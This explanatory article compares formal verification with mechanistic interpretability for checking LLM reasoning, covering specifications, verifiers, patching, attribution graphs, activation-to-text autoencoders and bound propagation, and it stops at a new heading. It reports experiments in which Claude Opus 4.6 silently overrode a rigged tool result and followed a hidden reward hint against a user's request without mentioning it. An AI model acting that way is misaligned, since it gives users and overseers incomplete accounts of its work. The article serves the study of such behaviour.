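# Formal verification and heuristic interpretability for the reasoning of large language models

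## What does each approach claim, and about what?

Formal verification and heuristic interpretability are two ways to assess how far people can rely on a computer system. Formal verification proves, by mathematical or mechanical deduction, that a system meets a precisely stated property in every case the property covers. Heuristic interpretability infers how a system computes from experiments on sampled inputs, and gives no guarantee beyond those inputs. Most of it belongs to mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this field as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, and traces its roots to the 1980s, long before it had a name.

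Researchers now apply both approaches to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and especially to the reasoning these models write out before they answer. But "the model reasons correctly" can mean several things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is fixed before training and typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, defines the model as a function

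p_θ : V^Fin → Δ(V)

where V is the vocabulary, V^Fin the set of all finite sequences of tokens, Δ(V) the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary, and θ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the prompt is "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 apples and gives away 5. How many apples are left?" The function takes this sequence of tokens and returns, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next.

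The model first uses an embedding table to replace each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. Current language models share a design called the transformer, which passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, from a dozen to more than a hundred. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward network.

Attention moves information between positions. For every token it computes a query, a key and a value vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the scores determine the weights in the sum of value vectors that updates the token. In models that generate text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Only attention can carry information about the 3, the 4 and the 5 to the last position of the apple prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The feed-forward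 network then transforms each token's vector separately, with matrix multiplications and a simple nonlinear function between them. Both layers add their output to the existing vector, so earlier information stays available to later blocks. A final layer converts the last vector into probabilities for the next token.

A decoding rule picks one token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. Most deployed systems draw at random instead, so their answers can vary from run to run. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the function again, until the model produces a token that marks the end.

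Because the number of blocks is fixed, each run can perform only a fixed number of computing steps in sequence, however hard the question. Barolo says this is why earlier models often failed at multi-step problems when they had to answer at once. A model that first writes intermediate steps gets more runs, and each run can use the text from earlier ones. This text is the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Developers now train models to produce it with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that in prominent published recipes the reward depends on the final answer and the format, not on whether the steps are valid. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) note in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that flagship models no longer let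 users turn reasoning off.

### Specifications, proofs and samples

A proof about a neural network needs an exact statement to prove, called a specification. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a pair (Φ, Ψ), where Φ is a condition on the input and Ψ is a condition on the output. A network N meets the specification if Ψ(N(x)) holds for every input x that satisfies Φ. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network meets its specification. In practice, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), it looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies Φ but whose output breaks Ψ. If the verifier can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved that the network meets the specification.

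Writing the specification is often the hard part. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier for animals. Specifying correct behavior would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could write one would probably not need the classifier. So people verify narrower properties, such as that small changes to an image do not change its label, or that a loan decision does not depend on gender.

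Two tiny networks from Bollig's notes show how a proof differs from a set of samples. Each takes two numbers and has three hidden units. The units apply the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. One of the networks computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂. If x₁ is larger than x₂, the network returns (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁; otherwise it returns 0 + x₂ = x₂. This proves that the network returns the larger of its inputs for every pair of real numbers.

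The other network has the same shape but untidy weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns values close to the maximum for three pairs of positive numbers, giving 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). But it returns 0.07 for (−10, −10), where the maximum is −10, so someone who saw only the three positive samples would wrongly guess that it approximates the maximum for all inputs.

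Verifiers differ in how far their verdicts can be trusted and how often they reach one. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every property it checks. A verifier can be one without being the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless, because it settles nothing. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a program that searches for counterexamples by trial and error and returns "true" whenever it finds none. This program is complete by the paper's definition because it confirms every true property, but it is unsound because it also confirms false properties whose counterexamples it misses.

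Even a sound verifier's guarantee covers only the object it analysed, normally a function on real numbers. Deployed networks run on hardware that rounds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound about the real-number function and still be wrong about the deployed program.

### Three claims about seven apples

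In the earlier example about Ann, the model writes "3 boxes of 4 apples make 12 apples. 12 − 5 = 7" and answers 7. Someone who wants assurance about this reasoning could make any of three claims.

- **The argument claim:** each written step follows from the problem and the steps before it.
- **The behaviour claim:** for all whole numbers a, b and c from 1 to 99, with c no larger than a × b, the network answers the same question with a × b − c under greedy decoding.
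- **The mechanism claim:** the network reaches its answer by multiplying the number of boxes by the apples per box and then subtracting the apples given away.

The argument claim is about a text, whose validity does not depend on what produced it. The behaviour claim is about the network as a function from prompts to answers, over a whole set of prompts, and ignores what happens between prompt and answer. The mechanism claim is about what happens in between.

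Two of these claims have to be stated carefully. The behaviour claim specifies greedy decoding because the final layer gives every token some probability above zero, so any model will occasionally produce a wrong answer under unrestricted random sampling. A specification that allowed such sampling would have to require the right answer with, say, 99.9% probability. In the mechanism claim, "multiplying and then subtracting" could describe a single run of the network that works out 7 before the model has written a word. It could also describe two runs, one that produces the token "12" and a later one that reads the 12 from the text and subtracts. A usable claim has to specify which runs and prompts it covers, and what would count as multiplying. The field has no settled standard for this, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) names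 the lack of a precise notion of a valid interpretation as one of the field's main difficulties.

### Why none of the claims implies another

A network could have memorised this one exercise along with its worked solution. It would reproduce the two lines about Ann, so the argument claim would be true. But it might print anything when asked about 47 boxes of 86 apples with 19 given away, where the right answer is 4,023, so the behaviour claim would be false. The mechanism claim would also be false, because the network reproduced memorised text without multiplying.

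A network that gets every such problem right could still write "3 + 4 = 7" before its answer. The sum is true and the answer is correct, but the argument is invalid because adding boxes to apples per box doesn't give the number of apples, and the 5 is never used. Puduppully and colleagues make this distinction in their checker for synthetic word problems. It tests the arithmetic of each step and, separately, whether the step uses the quantities that the problem calls for. A step that uses the wrong quantity fails even if that quantity has the same value as the right one.

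Perfect answers do not reveal which mechanism produced them either. The expression (a − 1) × b + (b − c) equals a × b − c for all numbers, but for Ann it gives 2 × 4 + (4 − 5) = 7, and the number 12 never appears. A lookup table with an entry for each problem would also answer every problem correctly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compute XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network made no errors, and they found that incompatible algorithms each matched its internal states perfectly by the criteria interpretability researchers use.

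Finally, even if the mechanism claim is true and the network does multiply and subtract, it may drop a carry in large products and answer 3,023 instead of 4,023. It may also write "3 + 4 = 7" before answering, because its text need not match its computation.

Strengthening a claim can close some of these gaps. If the network multiplies and subtracts *without error on every prompt in the set, and always prints the result*, then the behaviour claim follows. This stronger claim includes the behaviour claim, so anyone who makes it needs evidence for both. The same is true of the claim that the written steps are valid on every prompt and always end in the answer given.

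### What evidence each approach could bring

Formal methods suit the argument claim well. A person or a program can translate the two lines into a formal language such as that of Lean, a proof assistant. Liu describes Lean's kernel, its small trusted core, as checking definitions, statements and proofs mechanically. Software designers already use a similar method when an algorithm is too complicated to verify. They have it return each answer with a "witness", extra data that lets a simple checker confirm that answer. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) verifies the checker rather than the algorithm. A model's written reasoning can serve as the witness. A passed check covers only one answer, so the next prompt needs a new check.

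Somebody must also decide what the sentence means before the check can start. If Ann has 9 boxes of 4 apples and "gives away 5", she has 31 apples left if she gave away apples and 16 if she gave away boxes, and no proof assistant can determine which was meant. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes *computational verification*, which shows that an output meets a stated specification given certain inputs, from *semantic verification*, which would show that the output is right about the world and would need a formal model of the world.

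Experiments can estimate whether a reasoning step influenced a model's answer, but the step's validity does not depend on their results. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) let a model finish its reasoning many times from just before a step and many times from just after it, and compare how often it arrives at the same answer. This comparison estimates the step's influence, which can be high even if the step is invalid.

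The behaviour claim is unusually easy to prove in the apple example, because the set contains fewer than a million prompts and, under greedy decoding, one could run them all. Exhaustive testing of a finite set is a proof by cases, and here it would even apply to the deployed program, provided that the hardware gives the same result each time. But if twenty words in a longer problem each have ten acceptable substitutes, there are 10²⁰ versions, which is too many to run, so a verifier has to reason about whole sets of inputs at once. Testing a random sample takes far less computation but provides weaker evidence. If the model answers all of a thousand sampled prompts correctly, its failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so it could still get more than two thousand of the apple prompts wrong. Interpretability can improve on blind sampling by suggesting which inputs to test, such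 as problems with many carries if one component seems to handle carries.

Interpretability is meant to test the mechanism claim. A researcher might find an internal value that seems to stand for 12, change it to stand for 15, and see whether the answer moves from 7 to 10. If it doesn't, that counts against the hypothesis. If it does, the hypothesis has survived one of many possible tests. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), experiments can refute a scientific explanation but never prove it true. The hypothesis that the model multiplies and then subtracts also has serious rivals. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reviews proposals that language models do arithmetic with a loose collection of heuristics, or along two parallel pathways, one for the rough size of the result and one for its last digit. The paper itself argues that there are separate circuits for each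 digit position.

A proof could establish the mechanism claim if someone turned the claim into a specification. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour, and uses neural-network verifiers to obtain guarantees about them. What such a proof establishes depends on the property chosen. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that produces the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's internal activations. A proof that "multiply, then subtract" gives the network's answer on every apple problem would show only that the outputs agree. The same property would hold for a network that computes (a − 1) × b + (b − c), which reaches the same answer by different steps.

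## How do interpretability methods find out how a model reasons?

Networks can reach the same answers by different steps, so a claim about the steps needs evidence from inside the network. Researchers with full access to a model can read every number it computes and overwrite any of them during a run, but working out what the numbers mean is harder.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a question that seems to need two steps. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The network might do something similar in the single run that produces "Austin", or it might have memorised that Dallas and "capital" go with Austin, without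 using Texas as a step.

### Probing, ablation and patching

The values that a network computes during a run are its activations. They include the vector at each token position after each block. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from these vectors. To look for Texas, a researcher could write prompts about cities in many states, save the vector h at the last position after one of the middle blocks, and train a probe to predict the state. A linear probe computes

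p = softmax(Wh + b)

where softmax turns scores into probabilities, and training adjusts only the matrix W and the vector b. If the probe gives the right state for cities outside its training data, then h carries information about the state. The network may still make no use of that information, since later blocks can ignore much of what a vector contains.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular component to produce its answer. The researcher removes the component's contribution, runs the network again and checks whether the answer changes. Removing the contribution can mean setting the component's output to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on some other prompt. An unchanged answer is weak evidence that the component does nothing, because a network that can compute the answer in two ways can lose either one and still produce it.

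Patching asks a more specific question. The researcher first runs the network on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, which leads to "Sacramento", and saves the activations. Then comes the Dallas prompt, with one vector overwritten by its counterpart from the Oakland run. Let L be the network's score for "Sacramento" minus its score for "Austin". The effect of the patch is

(L_patched − L_Dallas) / (L_Oakland − L_Dallas)

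which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it moves the output all the way to that of the Oakland run. Repeating this for every block and position gives a map of where the difference between the two cities travels. The components that matter most form a candidate circuit. To measure its circuit faithfulness, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks how closely the rest reproduces the behaviour of the whole network.

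Patching a whole vector moves everything in it at once. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", the cause could be "California", "Oakland" or some mixture of the two. Testing the two-step hypothesis therefore requires patching units smaller than a whole vector.

### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward networks, are the obvious small units to study, but many of them respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

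A sparse autoencoder is a second, separately trained network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector f that is mostly zeros, and then rebuilds x from f. In one common design,

f = TopK(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of f is called a feature, and researchers label it by reading the passages on which it is active. A feature that is active on mentions of Austin, Houston and the Alamo might get the label "Texas".

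An autoencoder describes the network's state at one point, but explaining a mechanism also requires knowing the connections between points. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that these connections were hard to trace because a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They built circuits from transcoders instead. A transcoder has a sparse middle layer like an autoencoder's, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer.

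With transcoders in place and the attention weights held at their values for one prompt, the influence of one feature on a later one becomes a simple product. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the influence of a source s on a target t as

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. An attribution graph has a node for every input token, active feature and candidate output, and an edge for every such influence. Researchers then delete the weak nodes and edges.

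### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It does not reproduce the original activations exactly, so they added "error nodes" to make up the difference on each prompt. Nobody can interpret these nodes. The researchers also grouped features with related meanings by hand.

In the resulting graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" features and the capital-naming features then both feed features that promote the word "Austin". Besides this two-step route, the graph contains a shortcut: direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas.

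These findings describe the replacement model, which contains transcoders. To test the original model, the researchers set groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that were not capitals.

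They then swapped the state by suppressing the "Texas" features during the Dallas prompt and activating the "California" features from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is hard to explain if the answer came only from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Swaps to some places that are not US states also worked, but needed a stronger intervention.

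Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. The method holds activations before a chosen layer at their altered values, so direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's actual output. The feature labels can also be misleading, since one of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas, which is irrelevant to this question.

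The Dallas example is also one of the successes. The researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those explanations capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. They found several parallel routes on almost every prompt. The experiments give good evidence that Texas is an intermediate step on this prompt, but they don't show how much of the answer comes from the shortcut.

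### Predicting wrong steps from the graph

If attribution graphs show how a model computes a reasoning step, they might also show when the computation is going wrong. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model that writes out its steps but lacks the long search and backtracking of newer reasoning models. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, produces a statistical prediction, so it is not formal verification.

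The researchers collected the model's written reasoning on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions, and grade-school word problems from GSM8K. A simple program labelled each Boolean or arithmetic step as correct or incorrect. A larger language model judged the steps in the word problems, and the researchers reviewed a substantial share of the labels by hand.

They then replaced every feed-forward layer with a transcoder, built an attribution graph for each step, and pruned it to the nodes and edges that carried most of the influence on the output (80%, for example). Each graph became a fixed list of numbers from three families:

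- **Global statistics**, such as the number of active features and the probability of the output.
- **Node statistics**, such as the average and maximum activation of the features and their spread over the layers.
- **Topological statistics**, such as how densely connected the graph is.

A gradient-boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, learned to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong. The main metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

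| Task | Graph classifier | Best rival method | Graph classifier trained on all three tasks | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 58.81 | 65.18 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 76.45 | 90.51 | 37% |
| Word problems | 70.17 | 62.55 | 70.62 | 80% |

The first three columns of numbers are AUROC, and the last column is for a classifier trained on the same task. The best competing method in each row used only the model's output scores. Probes trained on the average activation vector of each step scored between 52.91 and 56.02, little better than guessing. The graphs therefore contain a signal about errors that simpler methods miss. The graph-based method kept its advantage on arithmetic expressions with five, seven and ten operators.

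The classifier is far from usable as an error detector, though. About 2 in every 1,000 Boolean steps were wrong, and to catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier would also flag about 790 correct ones per 1,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues say the method needs too much computation to serve as a practical verifier, and for pure arithmetic, the program that produced the labels already checks every step.

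The signal also transferred badly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on word problems, below the best competing method, and one trained on Boolean expressions scored 44.37, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks fixed most of this, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error, but apparently only if its training data includes each kind. The node statistics were more informative than the shape of the graph. Removing them lowered the arithmetic score to 88.31, while removing the topological statistics lowered it only to 90.89.

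The most interesting results are two cases in which the researchers corrected the model's error by changing a feature. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It found 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced the flag to one feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. They set that feature to zero and let the model continue from the same point. It then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In the second case, they strengthened a feature that was too weak. These interventions show that the features can cause errors in particular runs. Two cases are too few to show how often such repairs would work, or how often the same change would spoil a correct step.

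### Translating activations into text

Attribution graphs take a lot of work. Lindsey and colleagues needed one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and longer to validate it. Newer models also leave more of their reasoning unwritten. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking networks down into fully understood parts, towards work that could help safety within about 18 months.

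Several tools from 2026 turn activations directly into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point. A Jacobian records how small changes in one vector affect another, and the lens averages many Jacobians into one linear map per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, the improved lens revealed the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably.

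Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, went further and produced whole paragraphs. Their autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One receives an activation vector h and writes a description z. The other reads only z and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

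1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. It is 0 for a system that always returns the mean and 1 for perfect reconstruction. After a first round of training on text summaries the score was about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

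In one case, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still processing the question, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

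Other experiments test whether the descriptions capture something that influences the output. In one, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote the second, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time the couplet no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

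The change may have only made the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that another test avoids. A user asked for an odd number, but a hint in the prompt said that even numbers earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the hint. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change to the activations had less effect.

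Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions also contain many false statements, such as quotations and people's names that are not in the prompt. The rate of these errors stayed about the same throughout training. Statements about the general theme were true more often than specific ones, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that did not. The researchers could check only statements about the text, because there is no known correct answer to compare with a statement about the model's reasoning. The method is therefore better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them.

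### Single neurons reconsidered

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the reason for building sparse features. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Cammarata looks separately at a neuron's positive and negative activations, which the essay calls poles. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, an estimated 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

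The essay attributes many apparently random combinations to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

Other groups have since measured narrower properties. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied in another Qwen model raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

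In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to text about the Gospel writer John and to text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

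Labeling every neuron clearly is not enough to make a large model's computation readable, because each token depends on too many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token if its prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many for a person to follow in an explanation of one token.

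Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Reliability

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers ran a very large number of comparisons and, to demonstrate the problem, did not correct for them. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat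 an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. The random change in the odd-number experiment is a simple control of this kind.

A trained network can also have too many good explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied an XOR network small enough for them to list every candidate. Besides the competing algorithms, they found different circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and they found that the same algorithm could fit different parts of the network. Nobody can list all the candidates in a large language model, so a researcher who finds one good circuit usually can't know how many others would pass the same tests.

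Circuit faithfulness scores also depend on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that seemingly minor changes in method altered the scores considerably. For example, a researcher testing a circuit for the Dallas prompt might replace everything outside it with values from the Oakland run. Both prompts ask for a state capital, so the replaced parts still supply that information, and the circuit only has to change the answer from Sacramento to Austin. If the researcher sets those parts to zero instead, the circuit must also detect that the prompt asks for a capital. A circuit could therefore pass one test and fail the other without either result being wrong.

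Sutter, Minder and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). To claim that a network carries out an algorithm, a researcher needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The usual test is to change a variable through the map and see whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their maps passed this test perfectly on a language model with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

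The apple problem from the previous section shows how this can happen. The network that computes (a − 1) × b + (b − c) never produces 12, but it may still hold a = 3, b = 4 and c = 5 in its activations. A flexible map can then multiply 3 by 4 itself, and the researcher reads the result as the network's "12". To change the 12 to 15, the map can overwrite the 3 and 4 with 5 and 3. The network then returns 4 × 3 + (3 − 5) = 10, as "multiply, then subtract" predicts, so the researcher credits the network with a multiplication that the map did.

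One reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. This rules out the trick, but the conclusion then depends on the assumption that networks store their variables in a linear form. Another reply is to fit the map on some inputs and test it with interventions on others. A map that has memorised the answers for Dallas and Oakland should fail on Denver. Lindsey and colleagues had a further safeguard in the Dallas experiment, because they trained their features without reference to the question and fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions. They therefore could not adjust "Texas" until the swap worked.

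Shared benchmarks make it harder for researchers to choose a test that suits their own method. In 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which covers four tasks and five models. The best method for finding a given variable inside a network was one trained specifically to find it. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation vectors. Such a benchmark can show that one method beats another at a task, but the circuit that the better method finds may still be one of many that fit the model's behavior.

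The method is heuristic because, even with all these safeguards, a result covers only the inputs and interventions that the researchers tried. The Dallas experiment is evidence that "Texas" features influenced this model's answer to this prompt, and that replacing them with certain other features changed the answer in the expected way. It is reasonable to expect the same for Denver, but the Dallas experiment does not establish it. The statistical bound for a thousand sampled apple prompts does not apply here either, because it requires a random sample, and Lindsey and colleagues chose examples where their method had worked. Pushing a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value can also put the network into a state that no ordinary prompt produces, where it may behave differently than in normal use.

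## How is a property of a neural network proved, and how large can the network be?

To prove a property, a verifier has to show that no input satisfies the condition Φ while its output breaks the condition Ψ.

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how the main methods work. It computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and the property to prove is that y is at most 1.5 for every x in [−1, 1]. The property is true, because the formula is another way of writing the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 in this range. A verifier has to establish this from the network's weights.

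### Solvers

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can hold together. With a for ReLU(x) and b for ReLU(−x), the search for a counterexample becomes:

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- either x ≥ 0 and a = x, or x ≤ 0 and a = 0
- either x ≤ 0 and b = −x, or x ≥ 0 and b = 0
- y = a + b
- y > 1.5

The last line describes the forbidden output. Each "either/or" offers two options, so there are four combinations. Each combination leaves only linear equations and inequalities, which are easy for the solver to check. If a = x and b = 0, then y = x, which is at most 1 and so cannot exceed 1.5. If a = 0 and b = −x, then y = −x, which is also at most 1. The other two combinations give y = 0. No combination allows a counterexample, so the property holds.

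This method is sound and complete for networks made of ReLUs and linear layers, as long as the solver's arithmetic is exact. Its weakness is that the number of combinations doubles with each additional neuron. Good solvers skip many combinations by identifying which choices caused a contradiction and never trying those choices together again.

### Bounds and splitting

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, ranges that are certain to contain the network's values. In the simplest version, the ranges are intervals. If x lies in [−1, 1], then so does −x, and each ReLU returns something in [0, 1], so the sum y lies in [0, 2]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is loose because the two intervals are added without using the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. It therefore includes the case where both neurons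 return 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

Tighter methods keep track of this dependence. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (−x + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, which leaves y ≤ 1 and proves the property. Zonotopes also track the dependence. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) defines a zonotope as a set of the form Aν + a, where a is the centre, A is a matrix of coefficients and ν is a list of error terms that each range over [−1, 1]. Two neurons that depend on the same input share an error term, so it can cancel. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), limiting the number of error terms makes the computation faster but less precise.

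The lines are still only approximations. At x = 0, both neurons return 0, but the lines allow each to return 0.5. In a larger network, such errors can add up until the bounds are too loose to prove the property.

Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem. For x in [0, 1], the second neuron always returns 0, so even interval bounds give y in [0, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], the first neuron always returns 0 and the bounds are the same. The two halves cover the whole range, so y is at most 1 everywhere. In general, the verifier computes bounds for each part, discards the parts where the bounds prove the property, and splits the rest again. It can split the range of an input, as here, or split on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative.

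A neuron is undecided if its input could have either sign. With n undecided neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, and a verifier may have to check all of them. Suppose a network adds up the absolute values of n inputs, each computed by a pair of ReLUs as above. With every input in [−1, 1], the sum is at most n. Suppose the verifier uses interval bounds to prove that the sum is at most n + 0.5. Each input adds 2 to the bound if it still has its full range, and 1 if the verifier has split it at zero. A single unsplit input raises the bound to n + 1, so the verifier has to split every input. This creates 2ⁿ parts, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs.

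Linear bounds prove the same property without any split, since they give 1 for each pair. The computation a proof needs depends heavily on how tight the bounds are, but every known complete method takes exponential time on some networks.

### What transformers add

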